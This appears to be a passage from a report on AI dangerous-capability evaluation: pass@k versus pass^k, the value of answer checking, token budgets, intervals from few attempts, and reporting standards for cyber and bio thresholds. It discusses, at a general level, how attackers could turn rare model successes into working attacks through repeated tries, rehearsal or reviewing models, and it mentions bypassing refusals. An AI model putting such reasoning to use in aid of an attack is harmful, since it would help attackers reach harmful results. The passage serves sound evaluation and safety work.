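### At least once or every time

Researchers who test agents for business use often report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Its pass@8 is 100%, because any 8 of the 10 attempts include a success. Its pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of 8 has no failures.

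The two measures can rank models differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. A company that wants an agent to process refunds should prefer Opus 5, while someone who needs only one success and can recognise it might do better with Kimi-K3.

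*SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, defines "capability" as at least one success in three attempts and "reliability" as three in three. Capability scores were two to three times as high as reliability scores. If a safety framework defined capability this way, a single success would be enough to reach a capability threshold.

Counting one success in many attempts as a capability is too loose a standard when luck can produce the success. A program that guesses four-digit codes at random has a 9.5% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries, but finding it would not show dangerous hacking ability. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could keep submitting answers until it had tried every option. Evaluators can allow for luck by comparing a model's successes with what guessing or existing tools would achieve on the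 same budget. This comparison matters little for a task like writing a working exploit, where random guesses almost never succeed.

### What a check is worth

The study by McFadyen and colleagues has the best measurements of how much checking answers helps. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, with or without feedback on whether each was correct. The table shows how many percentage points the later submissions added to the score from the first.

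| Benchmark | Gain when told whether answers were right | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, models answered about 24% of questions correctly on their first submission, whether or not they would get feedback afterwards. The score then rose to about 50% with feedback and 33% without. Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, models could run code, so they could probably check some of their work themselves.

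The gains without feedback overstate what a user who can't check the answers would get. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The exception was SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

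These results come from repeated submissions within one attempt, so they measure the value of feedback rather than of fresh attempts. But fresh attempts also require feedback, since a user has to know which one worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

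Most hacking attempts are easy to check. A laboratory protocol is much harder to check because someone has to obtain the materials and carry it out. If it fails, that person may not know whether the protocol was wrong or they made a mistake.

She could have the protocols reviewed before trying any of them. Suppose a model writes a correct protocol 1% of the time, and a reviewer (an expert or another model) approves 80% of the correct protocols and 10% of the faulty ones. Out of 10,000 protocols, the reviewer approves 80 correct ones and 990 faulty ones, so about 7.5% of the approved protocols are correct. Asking the model for another 10,000 would give her more approved protocols, but still only about 7.5% of them would be correct.

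If she can carry out five protocols, the chance that at least one is correct is 32% with the review and 5% without it. The relevant k for laboratory work is therefore the number of protocols a user can carry out, not the number the model can write. A better reviewer would help her far more than additional attempts. If the reviewer approved only 0.1% of the faulty protocols, 89% of the approved ones would be correct.

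Evaluators therefore need to know how good the available checks are, and those checks may improve. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, using a language model to choose among several answers recovered much of the score lost on some benchmarks when only one submission counted. An amateur with a good enough reviewing model could pick out a success almost as well as the user who can recognise one.

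### Reach and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues measured both reach and reliability instead of choosing between the two standards. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five attempts, and reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks. On hacking challenges of average difficulty, they estimated that reach rose by about 49 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest, and reliability by about 22 points.

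The two-success rule excludes lucky successes, but a working exploit is just as useful to an attacker even if the model could never write it again.

Reliability is easy to misread because it covers only the tasks within reach. With five attempts per task, it can't be lower than 40%, since a task that the model solved less often would not count. It can also fall when a model improves. Suppose an old model has ten tasks within reach and solves each of them 90% of the time. A new model matches it on those and also solves ten harder tasks half the time. The new model's reliability is only 70%, although it has twice as many tasks within reach. A developer that set a threshold on reliability could conclude that the new model was less dangerous.

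### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

The two standards lead to different decisions on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete.

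AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. The journalist Vishal Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion.

The table gives the exact 95% interval for each success rate and compares it with three possible thresholds. The first threshold is based on whether an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts, and its column shows the probability of this if the true success rate is at the bottom of the interval.

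| Model and network | Successes | 95% interval | At least one success in ten | Succeeds more often than not | Succeeds at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 50% | Undecided | Ruled out |
| Later Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 95% | Undecided | Undecided |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | Almost 100% | Yes | Undecided |
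| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | Almost 100% | Yes | Undecided |

If the threshold is that a model can complete such an attack, both versions of Mythos Preview reached it with their first success, and no margin was necessary. If the threshold is an 80% success rate, the first version was below it and the later one could be above or below it. Establishing an 80% rate at this level of confidence would take 17 successes in a row, so even 12 out of 12 would not be enough.

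Untested attempts matter more for Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its attempts and completed 16 steps on average. A model with an 80% success rate would fail ten times in a row about once in ten million tests, so the evaluators can safely say that Opus 4.6 was below a threshold set at that rate. But the ten failures are also compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and an attacker with that rate would usually succeed within three attempts. Whether Opus 4.6 needed a margin for untested attempts therefore depends on the threshold.

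With so few attempts, one more success can also change the estimate substantially. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's later figure was 3 of 10. The extra success raises the interval's lower bound from 2.5% to 6.7%. The rise from three successes to six between the versions of Mythos Preview could be chance too. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least that large would occur 37% of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved.

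### How rare successes become common

A low success rate on a long task can rise quickly as models improve. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack in about 3% of its attempts. At 96% per step, it would complete 27%, and at 99%, 72%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular points, but a developer still should not dismiss a 3% success rate, because a modest improvement in the next version could make success common.

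Training can make a model's rare successes more frequent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a gap between pass@1 and pass@k shows that a model can produce solutions it doesn't produce consistently, which can be a reason to train it further to make those solutions more likely. The paper also warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after such training. If a developer has published a model's weights, outsiders can do the training themselves, so even a threshold that requires reliability should make some allowance for rare successes in an open-weight model.

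### Failures that defenders notice

AISI measured its success rates for The Last Ones on a network without active defenders, where a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of its 32 steps. The attacker would get through all of them without being stopped about 19% of the time, so a 30% success rate would fall to about 6% and a 60% rate to about 12%.

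An attacker with one particular target may get only one try, for instance if she depends on a stolen password that will stop working once someone notices it. In that case, evaluators should look at the success rate of a single attempt against a defended network. But an extortion gang that will take money from any company could attack 50 similar ones and, with a 6% success rate, expect three successes.

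Zero Energy was more realistic but still left out much of the defence. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range's machines had automated protection, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to incidents. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as internal, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

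All the attempts at Zero Energy shared that head start, so they were not independent evidence about a correctly configured network. The interval of 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra covers random variation between attempts at this one network, and another dozen successes there would add no evidence about how the model would do without the mistake. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test models from starting points both inside and outside the network. Testing more networks is more informative about networks in general than making more attempts at the same one.

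### "Can" and "reliably can"

Official descriptions of these results use both standards. After Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI said it was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had network access. After the unbroken series of successes on Zero Energy, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can "reliably" compromise any hardened organisation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

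The two statements are compatible because Haigh was talking about the range of targets. A model might succeed every time against one network and never against another. A framework that uses the word "reliably" should therefore define it as either repeated success at one task or success across many different ones, and give a rate. AISI gives a rate when it measures the length of hacking task a model can complete, counting only lengths at which it expects the model to succeed 80% of the time.

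Most thresholds don't say whether a model must succeed reliably or only once, but the answer can often be inferred from the threat. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity concerns a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws, and one success may be enough to cause the harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns models that could replace its whole research staff. A model that did a researcher's job properly one time in a hundred could not replace the staff unless something else could easily identify the good result.

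### Which threats need a margin for attempts

Searching for software flaws needs the largest safety margin, because an attacker can test each exploit immediately on her own copy of the program. Evaluators should base the threshold on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with k set to the number of attempts she could pay for. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Attacks on many organisations also need a margin, because the attacker can try another target after each failure, but evaluators should measure the success rate with defences in place.

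An attack on one well-defended target needs a safety margin for preparation and little or none for the attack itself. If the attacker can rehearse on a realistic copy of the network, she can make thousands of attempts to find a method that works before using it once. Evaluators would then treat the rehearsal as a search for software flaws and judge the final attack by its first-try success rate.

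For biological and chemical weapons, the margin should depend on the user. A novice can't judge the model's answers and can run only a few laboratory trials, so the model's typical performance is the better guide, with a small allowance for those trials and for help from a reviewing model. A well-funded team with experts can discard most faulty protocols and test many of the rest. Anthropic's two thresholds in this area, one for people with basic technical training and one for a well-resourced team, would therefore need different margins even if evaluators used the same tasks for both.

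In automated AI research, the need for a margin depends on how results are judged. If a program can score them, for example by measuring the speed of training code, a developer can run hundreds of attempts and keep the best, so rare successes count as long as getting one costs less than a researcher's time. If a person has to read and judge each result, their time limits the number of attempts, and the model has to be right often enough to be worth checking.

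## Reporting budgets and comparing evaluations

Evaluators cannot decide how large a margin a threat needs without knowing the budget behind each score. The same model can score very differently on the same tasks if one team allows more tokens or attempts than another.

AISI has shown how much the token budget can affect results for hacking. It estimates the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For leading models, the estimate is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and 14 hours with 50 million. If a threshold were set at 8 hours, these models would exceed it only with the larger budget.

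The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it extends beyond the tasks it is based on. According to AISI, the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. But another recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in budget, and both figures are well within the suite's range.

The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If task length doubled every four months at the small budget, a trend 60% steeper would mean doubling every two and a half months. A developer whose model was two doublings below a threshold would expect its models to reach the threshold in eight months by the first estimate and five by the second.

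Comparing trends from different organisations is risky when their token budgets differ. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months with its 2.5-million-token cap. AISI later noted that METR's results implied a similar 4.2 months for software tasks. But METR had given some recent models up to 32 million tokens per attempt, so the two figures might have been further apart if both organisations had used the same budget.

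### Cutting the larger test back

A test with a large budget usually contains the results of a smaller one. If evaluators recorded when each success occurred, they can work out what they would have seen with a lower token cap. McFadyen and colleagues write the score of attempt i at a budget of t tokens as

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where s_i is the attempt's final score and κ_i is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. An attempt that succeeded after 9 million tokens therefore counts as a success at 10 million and a failure at 2 million. Averaging over all attempts gives the score at every budget up to the cap.

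The formula suits tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. When a task gives partial marks, the formula can understate results at small budgets. An attempt that scored 0.40 after 10,000 tokens and 0.45 after a million would count as zero at any budget below a million. For such tasks, evaluators should use the best score the attempt had reached by t tokens.

Teams can then match the number of attempts. If one team made 10 attempts per task and another made 100, the second team can use the combinatorial estimator to calculate pass@10 from its 100 attempts. This is better than keeping only the first ten, because it averages over every possible group of ten.

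Matching token caps is harder when evaluators set limits in turns or hours. McFadyen and colleagues converted such limits by checking how many tokens their own agents had used by the time each limit would have applied. The published limits for SWE-Bench Pro were equivalent to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a 34-fold range. Those for Terminal-Bench were equivalent to between 932,000 and 7.3 million.

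Even a limit given in tokens can be ambiguous. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual budget for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 output tokens in one place and 64,000 total tokens in another. For agents, the two counts can differ greatly because the model rereads its earlier work at each turn. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000 on each of 100 turns produces 100,000 output tokens but uses 5.1 million in total.

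### Ten attempts against a hundred

Suppose two evaluators test different models on the same 20 tasks. The first makes ten attempts per task with a cap of 2 million tokens, and her model solves seven tasks at least once, for a pass@10 of 35%. The second makes 100 attempts per task with a cap of 10 million, and his model solves 14 tasks, for a pass@100 of 70%. The second model appears twice as capable.

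The table shows the second evaluator's records, with invented figures. The last column is calculated from the successes that came within 2 million tokens.

| Number of tasks | Successes in 100 attempts | Successes within 2 million tokens | pass@10 at 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 41.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Reducing the number of attempts to ten while keeping the 10-million-token cap lowers the second model's score from 70% to 41%. Lowering the cap to 2 million tokens brings it down to 30%. The first model is now 5 points ahead, but that is one task out of 20, so the evaluators can't tell which model is better at this budget.

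They could not have made this comparison from the published 70% alone. The second model's pass@10 would be 7% if it had solved each of the 14 tasks only once in 100 attempts, and 70% if it had solved them every time. The evaluators need the number of successes on each task and when each one came.

The first evaluator can't calculate pass@100 from her ten attempts. She can set limits on it with a simple method from Singh and Singh, provided her tasks are a random sample of the kind she cares about. If a and b are the lower and upper confidence limits on the share of tasks that remain unsolved after n attempts, then

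a^(k/n) ≤ share unsolved after k attempts ≤ b.

Her model left 13 of 20 tasks unsolved, so at 95% confidence a is about 41% and b is about 85%. Raising 0.41 to the tenth power gives almost zero, so pass@100 could be anywhere from 15% to almost 100%. To get a narrower range, she needs more attempts or a forecast that assumes something about the hardest tasks.

She has a similar problem with tokens. An attempt that stopped at 2 million tokens doesn't show what the model would have done next. If she saved the state of the environment as well as the text, she may be able to resume the attempt. Otherwise, she has to run it again or forecast the result.

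### Where matching falls short

METR has pointed out that a model told its budget may plan around it. The second model might spend its first 2 million tokens exploring if it has 10 million, but try the most likely solution immediately if it has only 2 million. Cutting the longer run back to 2 million tokens could then give a lower score than actually testing the model with that budget.

The second evaluator can check this by running some attempts at the smaller cap. Ten attempts at each of the 20 tasks would use at most 400 million tokens, or 2% of the 20 billion his full test could have used. He should use the direct results for the comparison if they are clearly better than the cut-back ones.

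Equal token budgets also don't guarantee equal amounts of work. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and some models need fewer tokens to do the same job. On four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured it, newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on tasks they could complete. Prices per token differ too. If a threshold depends on what an attacker can afford, evaluators should match budgets in dollars. For tracking long-term trends, tokens are usually more practical because price cuts don't change past results measured in tokens.

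Evaluators can give models equal budgets without giving them identical prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) separates how evaluators score answers from how they obtain them, and recommends the same scoring for every model. But a prompt that works badly on one model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one, so evaluators who want to know its full ability may need to adapt the prompt. In a threshold decision, they would keep the budget and scoring the same and use the best prompt they can find for each model.

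A fair comparison between evaluations can still omit information that the decision needs. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap so that it can compare results over time, although it accepts that the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate their time horizons. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt without it.

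The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, because it prevents the tasks from becoming too easy, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Newer models tend to gain more from extra compute on hacking tasks, so two models could look equally capable at 2.5 million tokens and differ widely at 50 million.

Developers face this problem when they compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum recommends consistent prompting and evaluating models at comparable stages of development. Equal sampling budgets are just as important, and they need to be large enough to show what the new model gains from extra compute. A developer that tested the old model only at a small budget should retest it at the larger one.

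McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models across a wide, shared range of budgets. The low end shows what people with little money could do with a model, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. A developer can then use the part of the range that fits each threat.

### What to state

The table lists the information that readers need to interpret a score or compare it with another.

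| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Attempts and successes for each task | A pass@100 of 70% can go with a pass@10 of 7% or 70% |
| Tokens | Cap per attempt, which tokens count, and reasoning effort | AISI's estimate rose from 2 to 14 hours with a larger cap |
| Turns and time | Every other limit, and how many attempts reached it | Limits on one benchmark ranged from 473,000 to 16 million tokens |
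| Stopping and selection | What ended an attempt, how many answers were allowed, and which one counted | A correct answer may come late, or the model may replace it |
| Feedback | What the model learned about its answers | Later answers added 25 points with feedback on one benchmark, and 9 without |
| Cost | Total spending, including on unsolved tasks | Failure after $2 is much weaker evidence than failure after $10,000 |
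| Remaining growth | Points gained in the last doubling of the token budget | If the score is still rising, it is a lower bound |

Stopping rules need particular care because they can look like minor details. On Terminal-Bench, models without feedback needed up to 14 submissions to achieve 90% of their eventual improvement from retrying. With feedback, they needed five. A limit of five submissions would therefore have reduced the improvement much more for models without feedback.

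Evaluators should also report repeated runs and any rule for giving some tasks more attempts than others. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, reported that they reran attempts in which a single call to the model had lasted 90 minutes. If evaluators give extra attempts to unsolved tasks, readers need the number of attempts for each task, because one figure no longer describes the whole test. Singh and Singh warn that the usual analysis of a fixed number of attempts doesn't apply in that case.

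Evaluators who keep full logs already have most of this information. They can calculate the remaining growth from the same attempts, without running the model again. That calculation covers only longer attempts, so they should also report how pass@k changed over the attempts they made.

A headline result can include its budget and still be readable. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's suite. Someone who sees only "16 minutes" would not know that a larger budget might change the result.

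### Measurements, intervals and forecasts

AISI's advice is mainly about token budgets. It tests leading models at several budgets and reports their reach and reliability at each, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. Singh and Singh, whose advice is about the number of attempts, want evaluators to separate measurements from inferences and to label forecasts as dependent on a model of how difficulty varies across tasks.

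In the worked example, the first evaluator would report a measured pass@10 of 35% and an interval for pass@100 of 15% to practically 100%. If she also fitted a curve and forecast a pass@100 of 55%, she would state the forecast's assumptions and how well the method had predicted held-out results. If she reported only the 55%, readers could mistake the forecast for a measurement.

If the threshold is a pass@100 of 50%, the distinction could determine whether the developer applies safeguards. The forecast is above the threshold, but the interval includes values on both sides. A developer that requires proof of danger before applying safeguards would not apply them, while one that requires evidence of safety before going without them would. Both need the interval because the forecast alone suggests more certainty than the test provides.

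Singh and Singh also point out that changing the token cap, the prompt or the scoring program changes what pass@k measures. Evaluators therefore can't combine ten attempts from an old test with ninety from a new one unless the setup stayed the same. If the cap rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens between the tests, they would first have to cut the new attempts off at 2 million tokens.

### Published standards

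*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could meet it by describing a poor test well.

The summary checklist includes the number of runs, the uncertainty of the results, performance under other test conditions, the exact model version and the methods used to get the model's best performance. It doesn't list token caps, turns or cost by name. A conscientious developer might include them under "sufficient detail" about those methods, but another could leave them out and claim to have given enough. McCaslin and colleagues mention an earlier checklist by Paskov and others that does call for compute budgets.

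STREAM is stronger on how results lead to a decision. Its checklist covers which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer set those criteria in advance. A developer that followed this closely would have to decide whether no successes in ten attempts was enough to rule the capability out. The checklist also covers predictions of near-term performance and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

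In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argued that the guide should acknowledge readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance. An insurer is unlikely to recalculate pass@10 from a table of successes, so for such readers the budget has to appear next to the score rather than in an appendix.

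The international network's July 2026 guide builds on NIST's draft and is more specific about some settings. It recommends that evaluators report the reasoning effort, how many times they ran each item, and how they combined the results. It also warns that the number of attempts affects pass@k. But the guide does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other documents for them. Budgets matter most for agents, since a hacking attempt can use thousands of times as many tokens as an answer to a multiple-choice question.

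The table above omits whether the model's safeguards were on during the test, which both STREAM and the network's guide include. Safeguards can reduce the effective number of attempts. If a model refuses eight of ten requests, only two of the evaluator's attempts show anything about its ability, but someone who later finds a way around the refusals would have all ten.

The network also advises evaluators to record which company served the model, since providers may run the same model with different context lengths or lower numerical precision. Two teams with equal token budgets could therefore be testing versions of different quality. The guide doesn't specify which of its practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. Per-task counts and token logs are good candidates because they come from runs the evaluators have already paid for.

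Publishing everything could help attackers. A criminal group, for example, might use a precise cost per success to decide which kind of attack to fund. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as AISI, and including a statement from that body. Developers could still publish most budget information safely, since the number of attempts and successes on "task 7" reveals little to outsiders who don't know what task 7 is.

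### What system cards report

Developers' system cards vary in how much they disclose about budgets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the reports were published. More recent cards include some of the items in the table, often in forms that are hard to compare.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives the number of attempts and the scoring rule for each of its three main hacking tests. The rules differ so much that a model with the same ability on every task would score very differently on the three tests. The last column shows the expected score of a hypothetical model that succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each task.

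| Test | Attempts per task | Scoring rule | Expected score at a 20% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 16 | pass@12 | 93% |
| Flawed web applications | 3 | pass@1 | 20% |
| Simulated network attacks | 16 | At least one success | 97% |

The difference exists because OpenAI uses the web applications to measure consistency. But readers can't treat a lower score on that test as evidence that the model is worse at attacking web applications than networks. With the number of successes on each task, they could calculate pass@1 for all three tests and compare them properly.

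The card for GPT-6 Astra uses different attempt limits again, including four attempts for reverse-engineering problems. The hypothetical model would score 59% under that rule, compared with 93% under the pass@12 rule in the earlier card. The difference hardly matters for Astra because its score was already close to 100%.

Budget details matter more for Astra's lower scores, such as its 0.42 on the coronavirus test, where the provisional threshold is 0.75. To judge whether that gap is large enough, readers need to know how much effort produced that score and whether more effort would have raised it.

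The card gives times for Astra's attacks on real software, such as 29 hours to break out of a browser. These times help defenders judge how quickly an attack could happen. They are less useful for comparing Astra with models in AISI's tests, because the number of tokens used in an hour depends on how fast the model runs and how many copies work at once.

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro addresses extra compute more directly, but it gives no figure for the "high levels" of inference at which Deep Think showed no greater hacking ability. If Google stopped at $50 per attempt, the finding is little evidence of what an attacker with $10,000 could do. It would be much more reassuring if the limit were $5,000.

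Early announcements, such as OpenAI's first statement about Astra and Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, can leave out sampling budgets. These omissions matter less when a developer is adding safeguards than when it is explaining why a model doesn't need them. A developer that relies on a low score to release a model without safeguards should publish the sampling budget used to get that score, so others can check how much the test might have missed.
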